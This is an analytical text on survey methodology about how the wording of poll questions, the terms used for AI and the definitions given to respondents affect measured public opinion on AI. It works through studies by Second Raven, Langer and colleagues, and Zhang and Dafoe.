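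Software now makes it possible to probe many more people. In the experiment reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), some respondents received a confirmation probe, which stated the software's interpretation of their reply and asked whether it was correct. This can catch misclassified replies but not made-up reasons, because a person may sincerely confirm a reason that played no part in the answer. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that interviews led by language models brought out considerations that a long standardised questionnaire had missed. Spoken and typed interviews also produced different styles of response, so what people seem to have considered depends partly on how the interview is done.

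Academic researchers have used cognitive interviews to test questions about AI, mostly to improve drafts. For *Patients' views on the implementation of artificial intelligence in radiology*, interviewers tested a questionnaire on 21 hospital patients due for a CT scan. Patients took some terms too generally and others too specifically, so the researchers used "doctor" and "artificial intelligence" as often as they could, to make clear that the questions were about AI replacing physicians. *AI Empathy as a Human Disposition in Generative AI Interaction* reports a think-aloud test with 15 students, after which the researchers reworded phrases about "AI's perspective" so that people would not take them to mean that AI has a humanlike point of view.

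Even respondents with technical knowledge can find survey questions about AI hard to answer. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes tests with software engineers at Google, eight of whom went through questions about their use of AI and their attitudes to it. The engineers struggled with questions that were vague or asked two things at once.

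These studies support the idea that people interpret questions about AI differently, but they did not measure how much the differences change a national result. The pilot survey in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) is designed in a way that comes closer to this. It has separate questions about AI systems that exist and those people envision, and about effects on respondents themselves and stories they have heard from others. A pollster could use these distinctions to see which kind of AI or source of information goes with a favourable answer.

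### Second Raven's interviews

One study did connect people's answers to a national poll question with what they had in mind. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven put Ipsos' statement to 500 US adults on 30 October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. The sample matched the census but was small, and Second Raven published the results in its own newsletter without describing its methods in detail.

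Half of the respondents agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed. Most had mainly pictured generative AI, such as ChatGPT. Others had pictured a fitness tracker, a voice assistant, medical software or a search engine's algorithm, and some had an abstract or futuristic idea of AI unconnected to anything they used. Second Raven gives no percentages for what respondents pictured and does not report whether those who pictured a chatbot answered differently from those who pictured a medical tool.

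It does report that answers differed greatly depending on which effects of AI people considered. About 64% considered only effects on individuals, such as finding information or saving time. Of these, 62% agreed that the benefits are greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance, or gains going mainly to large companies. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

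The overall result is a weighted average of the two groups, as in the earlier formula for published concern, but with frames in place of referents. For agreement, it is 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31, or about 51%, close to the reported 50%. The same calculation for disagreement gives about 20%, which also matches. The published numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but this does not show that frames explain the result, because splitting the sample by any other trait, such as height, would give an average that matched just as well.

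The formula shows how overall agreement could change even if agreement within each group stayed the same. If half of the respondents considered society instead of 36%, for example, overall agreement would fall to about 47%. Second Raven predicts that favourable results will decline in this way as AI's effects on society become more visible. That prediction assumes that people who start to consider society will answer like those who already do.

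Some of Second Raven's claims go further than its numbers support. It calls the two groups' answers nearly opposite, and they do differ by far more than chance could explain. But the group that considered society had about 180 people, so chance could easily account for its gap between 39% and 31%, and the group may just have been divided.

Second Raven also describes its overall result as familiar, but only 20% of its respondents disagreed with the statement, compared with 41% of Ipsos', so the study did not reproduce the even split it set out to explain. Chance can't explain this gap either. A middle option might explain it, since 30% of Second Raven's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 17% of Ipsos', but the article does not list the answer options.

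### Does the frame cause the answer?

A person's frame is separate from the referent. Two people who both picture ChatGPT have the same referent, but their frames differ if one thinks of the hours it saves her and the other of translators losing work. Two people who both worry about jobs have the same frame, but their referents differ if one is worried about chatbots and the other about factory robots. Second Raven claims in its subtitle that opinion depends on what people think "AI" means, which is the referent, but its numbers are about frames.

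The difference affects how to read a poll. Ana and Ben, the invented respondents, pictured different things and did not disagree about anything. But if both picture a chatbot and only Ben counts its effect on other people's jobs, they may disagree about how much those people matter when judging AI. If so, the frame is part of their opinions, and a pollster who removed its influence would remove some of the opinion too. Or Ana may not have thought of other people's jobs because the question was vague, and would change her answer if someone mentioned them.

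Second Raven writes that outcomes were "determined entirely" by what people were thinking about. Its data can't establish this, because nobody assigned the frames at random. The same percentages imply that about 22% of the people who agreed with the statement had considered society, compared with about 69% of those who disagreed. This suggests it is equally plausible that people who already dislike AI bring up its effects on society to justify their answer. After they answered, the interviewer asked what they had been picturing, which gave them a chance to do so.

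The effects on society that Second Raven gives as examples are also all harms, though such effects could include new medicines or a richer economy. If most of the people counted as considering society were those who mentioned a harm, the group would be critical of AI almost by definition. A third factor could also produce the pattern. For example, people who follow the news closely may both think more about society and be more critical of AI.

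Pollsters can avoid part of this problem by naming the frame in the question, so that people don't choose it themselves.

| Survey | What people judged | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Raven, October 2025 | Benefits and drawbacks, considering only individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Second Raven, October 2025 | Benefits and drawbacks, also considering society | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Impact on the ease and convenience of daily life | 41% | 24% |
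| YouGov, August 2025 | Impact on American society in general | 24% | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Benefit or harm to "yourself" | 24% | 43% |

YouGov's respondents were more positive about AI's impact on daily convenience than about its impact on society. The same people answered both questions, so a difference between optimists and pessimists can't explain the gap. Across its 30 countries, Ipsos found a similar gap between what people expected for themselves and what they expected for their country. On average, 38% expected AI to make their own job better and 16% expected it to make their job worse, while 31% expected it to make their country's job market better and 35% expected it to make the job market worse.

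However, people asked to think about themselves do not always answer favourably. In Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* for its August 2024 survey, the question about whether the increased use of AI would bring benefit or harm begins "Thinking about yourself", and far more people expected harm than benefit. Because the question was about increased use, people may have considered a future in which AI takes their job, while Second Raven's respondents were thinking of tools that already save them time. How far ahead people look may matter as much as whose interests they consider.

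Naming society may also make less difference than it appears to from Second Raven's numbers. When YouGov asked how people felt about AI in general, without mentioning society, 24% were positive and 38% negative. The split was almost the same, 25% to 36%, when the same people judged AI's benefits and drawbacks for society. Perhaps many of them were already thinking of society when they answered the general question. The two questions also differ in other ways, whose effects may have cancelled out.

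A better test would randomly assign one group to weigh the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and another to weigh them for society, with the same product and answer options. A third group would get Ipsos' original wording. If the third group's answers were closer to the first group's, that would support Second Raven's view that people usually judge AI by their own experience.

### Do experts and the public judge the same thing?

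AI experts are much more positive about AI than the public is. The most detailed comparison, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people living in the US who had written papers for, or presented at, AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about AI's impact on how people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected it to be positive.

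Second Raven suggests that the two groups may be reasoning about different things. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) similarly suggests that people who worry about AI making decisions may imagine autonomous general intelligence instead of the statistical models now in use, and that experts and the public often use the term "AI" differently. Neither tested the idea. A simpler explanation is that the two groups have roughly the same technology in mind and disagree about what it will do.

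If the gap between experts and the public exists because they picture different things, it should shrink when a question is more specific. Some results fit this explanation. While 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall, about three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, the gap reversed, and 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs. Very few Americans think first of driverless vehicles when they hear "AI", so some may not have connected it with trucks. But experts may also just be more confident that driverless trucks will work.

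Other results suggest that the public and experts really do disagree. McClain and colleagues found that 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. But 56% of the public were highly concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of experts. If the two groups were picturing entirely different systems, it would be surprising for them to agree so closely on two of the dangers.

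The experts also disagree among themselves. 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. They all work on AI, so it seems unlikely that the men and women use the word differently enough to explain the gap. They presumably differ in what they expect, or in which effects they give most weight, and the same could be true of experts and the public.

The question about personal benefit is a poor test of either explanation, because experts earn their living from AI and most other people do not. It produced one of the largest gaps, with 76% of experts and 24% of the public expecting AI to benefit them more than harm them. The question fixes the frame by asking people to think about themselves, but their circumstances still differ. An engineer who expects to gain from AI and an illustrator who expects to lose from it may both be right, and may even agree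 on every prediction about the technology.

McClain and colleagues also interviewed 30 of the experts in depth but no members of the wider public, so we can't tell from their study whether the two groups had different systems in mind. Picturing different systems may explain some of the gap, especially on questions about jobs. For now, there is better evidence that the two groups expect different things from AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put the same probe to both groups.

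## Whether a different word for the same system changes the answer

Asking people what they had in mind can change it, so researchers can run a term experiment instead. They split respondents into groups at random, give each group the same question with a different word for the same system, and compare the answers. If people who read "algorithm" answer more favourably than people who read "artificial intelligence", and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the word caused it, because the groups are otherwise the same on average. A difference caused only by the choice of word is called a term effect.

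The earlier formula for published concern helps to interpret such experiments. Suppose that a share *p*₁ of people picture robots when they read one word and a share *p*₂ when they read another, and that the word affects nothing except what people picture. As before, *r* is the share who express concern among people who picture robots, and *f* the share among everyone else. The difference in published concern is then

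*C*₁ − *C*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*r* − *f*).

Suppose 60% of respondents picture robots when they read the first word and 10% do when they read the second. If 70% of those who picture robots express concern (*r*), and 30% of those who picture something else do (*f*), the first word produces 20 points more concern. If *r* and *f* are both 50%, the two words produce the same result. So when a new word leaves the answers unchanged, either both words bring the same things to mind or people judge the different things alike. A word might also change *r* and *f*, for example by making the same machine sound cleverer, which the formula leaves out.

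### Changing a word and changing a message

Many experiments on how to talk about AI change more than a word. In message framing, researchers give people information or an argument. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used a nationally representative online survey to compare a text that presented AI as social progress with one that presented it as a Pandora's box. People who read the progress text were more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. The texts gave people reasons to support or oppose the technology, so this difference is not an effect of terminology.

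The same experiment also tested more directly whether what people picture matters, by showing some participants images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, and others no images. The images made no difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the texts. If answers to general questions about AI depended heavily on what respondents pictured, a menacing film character should have reduced support. Perhaps an image on a screen does not replace the idea of AI that a person already has.

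Even a short label can convey information. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read a policy article with or without an AI label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few wider effects. It also gave one group a fact about the article that the other group lacked, whereas an experiment that varies only the term for a system should give everyone the same facts.

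### Ten names for an unspecified machine

The most detailed experiments on terms predate the release of ChatGPT. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) studied the names for systems that make decisions or help people make them, such as software that sorts job applications. Earlier researchers had called these systems anything from a "computer" to a "sophisticated statistical model", often telling participants little else about them.

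In the first of two experiments, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each saw one of ten terms: "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" or "technical system". They rated their term on six properties, each on a scale from 1 to 5, without being told what the system did.

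The term explained 44% of the variance in familiarity, meaning that differences between the ten groups' averages accounted for that share of the variation in people's ratings. It explained 36% of the variance in tangibility, or whether people had a clear picture or shape in mind. It explained less of the variance in the other properties: 18% for competence, 14% each for controllability and human-likeness, and 11% for complexity.

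Participants rated computers 4.34 for familiarity, AI 2.98 and sophisticated statistical models 2.29. They rated AI as more human than anything else on the list, though its average of 2.39 was still below the midpoint. They also considered robots more controllable than AI (3.93 compared with 3.52), which fits poorly with the idea that people fear losing control of AI because they picture robots.

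Many of these differences may have arisen because participants pictured different systems, since they read no description tying the ten words to the same one. Someone rating "computer" probably thought of the machine on their desk, which really is more familiar than a statistical model. The experiment shows more about what each word brings to mind than about how renaming a system changes people's view of it. That is still useful to pollsters, because many of their questions about AI give respondents little more than a word. Langer and colleagues also asked participants to explain their term and give an example, which could have shown what each group had in mind, but did not report the answers.

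The same participants then compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks. The term made no detectable difference to their ratings. Averaged over the tasks, ratings for the other nine terms ranged from 0.14 points below to 0.04 points above those for "artificial intelligence" on a five-point scale. The task mattered far more, since people rated machines about 1.8 points higher for predicting the weather than for diagnosing mental illness. With about 40 people per term, each comparison has a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point, so the experiment can't rule out small effects of the term.

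Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as "not a human". Someone asked whether an algorithm would diagnose depression better than a person may think mostly about what the job requires, and would do the same if the word were "robot". The researchers suspect the terms would have mattered more if people had rated how well the system would do each task, with no mention of humans.

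### Two jobs under six names

In their second experiment, with 622 people, Langer and colleagues did describe a system. They borrowed their scenarios from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee on how people view decisions made by algorithms. Some participants read that the system uses data on how often components have broken down to assign Chris, a factory worker, to check a component. Others read that it evaluates Chris's performance at a call centre by analysing the content and tone of his calls. All participants read that the system decides without human intervention.

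The researchers chose the names by using a language model to sort the ten original terms into four groups by meaning, then taking one term from each. They added "algorithm", Lee's word, and "robot", because the other terms do not suggest a body. A seventh version of each scenario had a human manager. Participants rated how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted its quality. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

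| Who or what decides | Call centre, fairness | Call centre, trust | Factory, fairness | Factory, trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
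| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

People rated the call-centre system lowest for fairness and trust when it was called "artificial intelligence". After adjusting for people's interest in technology, Langer and colleagues found that "algorithm" scored 0.72 points higher than "artificial intelligence" for fairness and 0.56 points higher for trust. "Robot" scored 0.52 points higher for trust, but its fairness score was not clearly different. "Statistical model" had the largest advantage, at 1.0 point for fairness and 1.1 for trust.

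Langer and colleagues' regression estimates these advantages only for the call centre, though they describe them as overall advantages. At the factory, most of them shrank or disappeared. People there trusted the "algorithm" slightly less than "AI", and the "statistical model" went from the most trusted of the six systems to the least trusted. The job also affected ratings more than the name did. "AI" scored 2.6 points higher for fairness at the factory than at the call centre, while the largest gap between two names within either job was about one point.

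The results for "algorithm" and "robot" are fairly weak evidence. Each average in the table comes from only 40 to 48 people, and the researchers compared five terms with AI on three outcomes. By a rough calculation, only the advantage of the statistical model would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for fifteen comparisons. Experiments with small groups also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large differences stand out from chance. Some of the statistical model's advantage may also have come from the word "sophisticated", which is praise, rather than from the change of name.

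The third outcome was procedural justice, which participants rated on seven items, such as whether the procedures were free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The term made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that a term might raise ratings on one item and lower them on another, so the effects cancel out in the average.

The wording of the items suggests a simpler explanation. The fairness and trust questions repeated the name, so people said how much they trusted "the algorithm" or "the robot" to do a good job. The justice items referred only to "those procedures", and people may have been thinking less about the name by the time they reached them. The scenario also determined some of the answers, since it contained nothing about Chris expressing his views or appealing.

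### Why one finding replicated under some names and not others

Lee had told her participants that an "algorithm" made the decisions. They trusted it less than a human manager to evaluate work, and thought its evaluations were less fair. For assigning work, which seems to need less human judgment, the differences were small and could be due to chance.

Langer and colleagues repeated the comparison under all six names. At the call centre, people rated the manager as fairer and more trustworthy than every system. At the factory, fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the manager and any system. Both findings agree with Lee's.

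Whether people trusted the factory manager more than the system depended on what the system was called. They trusted the manager significantly more than the algorithm, the AI, the automated system and the statistical model, but not significantly more than the computer program or the robot. A researcher repeating Lee's study would therefore have replicated her result with the term "computer program" but not with "artificial intelligence".

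Lee's result did not replicate with some of the words, including "algorithm", the one she had used herself. A change of word can't explain the failure with "algorithm". The participants may have differed, or chance may have affected one of the studies.

Dividing the results into significant and non-significant also makes some of the names look more different than they are. Respondents trusted the robot 0.24 points less than the manager, and the AI 0.44 points less. Only the result for the AI is significant, but the 0.20-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence of a real difference between the computer program, which respondents trusted 0.10 points less than the manager, and the algorithm, which they trusted 0.64 points less.

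Langer and colleagues suspect that differences in wording explain some of the conflicts between published studies. Lee found that people preferred a manager to an "algorithm" for hiring. Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues found that people preferred an "AI technology" to a human for university admissions. If the names caused this contrast, "AI" was the more attractive one, the reverse of the call centre result. But hiring and admissions are different tasks, so the names may have had little to do with it. Either way, there is no sign that one name always gets better ratings than another.

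### Anxiety about computers and advice from chatbots

Names may also affect how anxious people feel. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, 2020) reports a first study, with 705 participants, that gathered words related to AI, and a second, with 552 participants, that tested how these words affected anxiety. People viewed "computers" more positively than "robots" or "new technologies".

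This result fits what Langer and colleagues found about the familiarity of computers, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Ragot and colleagues published it as a one-page conference abstract that does not give the size of the effect. "New technologies" also covers far more than AI, so people who read that phrase may have been anxious about something else.

In a more recent study, *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Kausel, Chacón and colleagues (2026) compared "algorithm" with other names, including "chatbot", a word that ChatGPT made much more common. They first asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under one of several names. The tasks were predicting stock prices and measuring romantic attraction. They then randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task, and measured how much people followed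 the advice.

The usual measure of this, known as the weight of advice, is

*W* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 120 and settles on 110 has a *W* of 0.5, while someone who ignores the advice has a *W* of 0. On both tasks, people preferred an algorithm to a chatbot and were more likely to follow the algorithm's advice. Unlike Langer and colleagues' experiments, the study therefore provides evidence that a name can affect what people do as well as the ratings they give.

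However, people may have thought they were choosing between two different kinds of software, because "chatbot" suggests a product designed for conversation. They could reasonably doubt that such a product can predict stock prices and have more faith in an algorithm built for the purpose.

This makes the result harder to apply to polls about "AI". Many Americans think first of a chatbot when they hear the term, so some of the distrust of chatbots might carry over to AI. But an experiment that compares "algorithm" with "chatbot" can't show how much. Pollsters would learn more from a large experiment that compared "AI" with "generative AI" and "AI chatbots" in a question they already ask every year.

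### Agreement that did not depend on the word

For *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe tested different terms on a much larger sample. They took a statement from a 2017 European Union survey, that robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management, and made three versions of it: one about AI, one about robots, and one about both. Each of their 2,000 American respondents saw one version, chosen at random. Across the three versions, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between versions were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

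This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result in a small study. *Appendix C* to Zhang and Dafoe's report shows that people who read "robots" agreed slightly less strongly than people who read "AI", by 0.09 points on a scale from −2 to 2, with a margin of error of about 0.1. The true difference is unlikely to be much more than 0.2 points in either direction. According to *Appendix A*, Zhang and Dafoe usually replaced "don't know" answers with the overall average, which pulls the groups closer together. But only about 10% to 13% of each group gave such an answer, so replacing them can't have hidden a large effect.

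One explanation is that almost everyone accepts the statement whichever word it contains. About 93% agreed, leaving out the people who didn't know. Enthusiasts and opponents of AI can both say that a technology needs careful management, because saying so commits them to little and could mean anything from fitting a guard around a factory robot to banning some kinds of software.

The question still left some room for answers to differ. Among Americans, 52% totally agreed and another 30% tended to agree, so a more alarming word could have moved people from the second answer to the first. In the original European version, the share who totally agreed ranged from 38% in Malta to 75% in Sweden. Those differences may partly reflect translation or habits of answering surveys, but they show that group averages can differ even when nearly everyone agrees.

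The other explanation is that people judge AI and robots alike on this point. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did understand the two words differently, since they ticked different technologies as using "AI" and as using "robotics". In the formula, *p* would then differ between the two versions, while *r* and *f* would be about equal. Respondents could have pictured quite different machines and still agreed that each needs careful management. If so, the 82% is a solid finding about public opinion, but it gives a government very little guidance on what to do.

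### A different machine instead of a different word

Zhang and Dafoe also asked the same 2,000 people how much they supported developing AI and, separately, high-level machine intelligence. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, they defined the second as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human today. The comparison doesn't test the effect of changing only the term, because each respondent answered both questions and the two terms refer to different things, each with its own description.

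Support for developing AI was 41%, with 22% opposed. For high-level machine intelligence, support was 31%, with 27% opposed. Average support on a five-point scale was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence, with a margin of error of 0.04. The difference is clear but small, considering that the second question was about machines that could do most people's jobs better than they can.

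People's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.61, so each accounts for about 37% of the variance in the other. The underlying attitudes are probably more closely related than this, because answers to single survey questions vary for trivial reasons, which lowers correlations. But some of the agreement may come from people who tend to choose the same point on any scale, or who pick the middle option when they are unsure. On the two questions, 28% and 29% of respondents neither supported nor opposed development. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that people have one general attitude to AI and apply it to whatever kind a pollster mentions.

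Averages and correlations can also hide changes in which groups are more supportive. With other characteristics held constant, college graduates supported developing AI significantly more than people with a high-school education or less, but the two groups supported high-level machine intelligence almost equally. People aged 54 to 72 were less supportive of AI than those under 38, but about as supportive of high-level machine intelligence. A pollster who left "AI" undefined might therefore find an age gap or not, depending on how many respondents had advanced machines in mind.

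### Language that makes AI sound human

Words other than the name might also affect people's view of AI. Critics object when journalists write that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates", because such language may lead readers to overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it does, with 815 people in the US between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

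The articles were about either large language models or recommender systems, and the researchers edited each set into two versions. In the human-sounding version, readers learned that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers kept the names of the technologies nearly the same and mostly changed the verbs and descriptions around them.

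Hou and colleagues measured changes in views on thirteen outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They relied mainly on Bayes factors, which compared how well the data fit two hypotheses: that the style of language has an effect, and that it doesn't. Unlike a nonsignificant result in an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, or at most a very small one.

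For the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether people expected AI to match human teachers, but with thirteen outcomes, one weak result could easily be due to chance.

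A separate group of 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's impact on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also seemed less confident that testing can make AI safe, but this is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The warnings did not noticeably change how much responsibility people gave to users or developers. Because the warnings changed some opinions within a single session, fixed opinions can't explain why the human-sounding language had so little effect. An argument also changed people's opinions in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment.

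Hou and colleagues asked all participants the same questions, whichever version of the article they had read. In Langer and colleagues' second experiment, the changed word appeared in the questions about fairness and trust. A new name in a question may affect answers because it identifies what people are judging, whereas a lively verb in an earlier article does not. Hou and colleagues' readers also had several pages of explanation to go on, much more than a few sentences about Chris. Hou and colleagues add that small effects might build up over months of reading, which a single session can't show.

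Human-sounding descriptions may have more influence on beliefs about the systems themselves. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion videos changed which mental capacities participants attributed to the models. The videos had different scripts, so the effect came from a whole message rather than a single word. The study also measured beliefs about what language models are like, whereas Hou and colleagues asked mostly about responsibility, jobs and risks.

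### Which questions depend on the word

The choice of word seems to matter most when people have to describe the system itself. Asking whether AI is familiar, has a shape or seems human is close to asking what the word means, so people give different answers for "computer" and "robot". A pollster who wants to know how human or complex a particular product seems to people should use the product's name.

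A system's name affects judgments of fairness and trust in some settings but not in others. In Langer and colleagues' call centre, average trust in the six systems ranged from 2.48 to 3.67, compared with 4.60 to 5.28 in the factory. Langer and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that people are surprised to read that software evaluates an employee, and look for clues about whether it can do so properly. If the scenario contains few facts, the name is one of those clues. Assigning a maintenance check in the factory is less surprising, so people have less reason to think about the name. With only two tasks to compare, though, the difference could come from something else, such as the greater harm a bad evaluation could do to the employee.

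The choice of word seems to affect answers less when people compare machines with humans or respond to a principle that most of them accept, such as the need for careful management. The evidence for the comparison with humans is one experiment with small groups. The evidence on careful management is much better, but it comes from a single statement, and a more demanding statement might give a different result. For example, people might support a ban on AI in hiring but not a ban on computer programs in hiring.

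Pew's question about concern and excitement seems closer to the call centre case than to the statement about careful management. It describes no particular system, and many people have mixed feelings about the subject, so the word "AI" may affect its results more than it affects agreement with a principle that 82% of people accept. Pew could test this by asking a random half of its sample the usual question and the other half a version about chatbots or computer programs.

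Langer and colleagues expect a system's name to matter less when people know more about the system, for instance that its predictions were accurate in 95% of cases when its developers tested it. Neither of their experiments included such details, so they could not check this.

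## Whether a definition or a named use settles what is being judged

A pollster who doesn't want to rely on the word "AI" alone can have respondents first read a primer (a definition or set of examples). The pollster can also ask about named uses, such as translation or facial recognition, instead of AI in general. Both methods are meant to get everyone to judge the same thing. Survey researchers disagreed about how far to pursue that aim well before AI became a common subject for polls.

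### The same words or the same meaning

One US government survey asks people whether they had more than one job last week. Suppose a respondent babysits for several families and asks the interviewer whether that is one job or several. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) contrasts two ways of handling this. In strictly standardised interviewing, the interviewer doesn't answer and encourages the respondent to interpret the question herself. Everyone hears the same words, and no interviewer can steer the answers. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer explains that the government counts this as one job. Respondents hear different words but are more likely to interpret the question the same way.

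*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared standardised and conversational interviewing in a laboratory. Professional telephone interviewers questioned people who answered on behalf of invented characters, so the researchers knew the right answers. If a character babysat for one family, people nearly always answered correctly under either method. If the character babysat for several, they often answered incorrectly in standardised interviews. Conversational interviewing made answers in such unclear cases almost 60% more accurate, but the interviews took more than three times as long.

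The laboratory result doesn't show how often real respondents are in the babysitter's position, so Conrad and Schober had interviewers telephone 227 people twice, about a week apart, with the same ten questions about housing and purchases. The first interview was always standardised. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) reports that people changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational, compared with 11% when it was standardised again. People who said they had bought something also applied the official definition correctly in 95% of cases in conversational interviews, compared with 57% in standardised ones.

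Written definitions can also make a difference. In the early 1990s, researchers found at least one poorly defined term in each of seven questions from national health surveys, and the estimates changed significantly when they defined the terms. In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found that conversational interviewing, which lets interviewers explain things, improved the answers in a national face-to-face survey. The usual objection is that each interviewer will explain things differently, but the answers did not depend much more on who did the interview.

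This research gives good reason to explain unclear terms, but its interviewers had official definitions to work from. A pollster who asks about AI in general may not have decided what the term covers, in which case an interviewer would have nothing to look up if a respondent asked which AI the question meant. Most polls about AI don't have interviewers anyway. Dreksler and colleagues report in their overview of public opinion that 91% of 175 studies took place online. The obvious substitute is a written primer, which also satisfies the rule in standardised interviewing that if anyone hears a definition, everyone must. However, a primer can't be adapted to a particular person's confusion.

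### Clarifying an opinion question

An opinion has no official right answer, so explaining a term might help less than it does with jobs or furniture. Hubbard and colleagues tested this in June 2011 with 490 people who had just completed a national telephone survey on the economy. Interviewers asked them five of the factual questions and five of the opinion questions again, using the conversational method with about half of them. On the opinion questions, people changed 27.8% of their answers in conversational interviews and 19.7% in standardised ones. On the factual questions, they changed 9.0% in conversational interviews and 6.8% in standardised ones.

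Hubbard and colleagues take the additional changes as a sign that people understood the questions better. That interpretation is less certain for opinions than for purchases, where Conrad and Schober could check what people had bought. An explanation may clear up a misunderstanding, but it may also give people a new reason to favour one answer.

Some of the definitions explained the subject of the question, such as driving while drowsy, and others explained the answer options, such as "extremely risky". Explaining the subject made no clear difference, since people changed 20% of their answers with the explanation available and 17% without it. For the answer options, people changed 40% of their answers with the explanation available and 23% without it. AI primers nearly always explain the subject and leave respondents to interpret words like "concerned" and "benefit", so they may be clarifying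 the less important part of the question.

Five questions are limited evidence for that conclusion, though. Most people already know what drowsy driving is, whereas "AI" can mean a film recommender or a humanoid robot. Some definitions of the answer labels were also odd. Interviewers explained that "extremely risky" meant driving drowsy would cause an accident every time, which is probably not what most people mean by it. But the pattern remained when Hubbard and colleagues left that question out.

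### What three primers cover

Before asking respondents whether they supported the development of AI, Zhang and Dafoe told them that AI means "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence". They added that AI can do this without explicit human instructions, and listed five current applications for each person, drawn at random from 14 that included translation, image classification and disease diagnosis.

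IWM Tübingen in Germany used a much narrower definition in a panel study with participants in the US. *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the study's last survey, defined AI as language-based, generative systems like ChatGPT and Claude, as well as assistants like Siri and Alexa.

The third comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process designed to find patterns in large amounts of data and use them "to make predictions or support decisions".

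The table compares the wording of these primers with the four kinds of system that "AI" most often calls up.

| Primer | Robots | Recommender systems | Chatbots | Imagined superhuman machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General attitudes toward AI* | Included if they do work that needs intelligence | Included | Included | Fit the definition, but the examples are all current |
| IWM Tübingen | Excluded | Excluded | Included | Excluded, except perhaps as future chatbots |
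| FrameWorks Institute | Only their software | Included | Included, though people may not see writing as prediction | Hard to fit |

The same person could honestly give a different answer after reading each of the three primers. Someone who likes ChatGPT but worries about software that screens job applicants should be positive after reading the Tübingen primer and less so after reading either of the others. The primers also differ in how independent they make AI sound. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents read that AI can make decisions without explicit instructions, whereas the FrameWorks Institute wants people to hear that it supports decisions. A respondent who worries about losing control of machines would find the first description more alarming, even if both referred to the same program.

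What Zhang and Dafoe's definition covers can also shift, because whether a task "usually requires" human intelligence depends on what machines can already do. Someone who has used translation software for years may no longer think translation usually requires human intelligence, in which case the definition itself would be subject to the AI effect.

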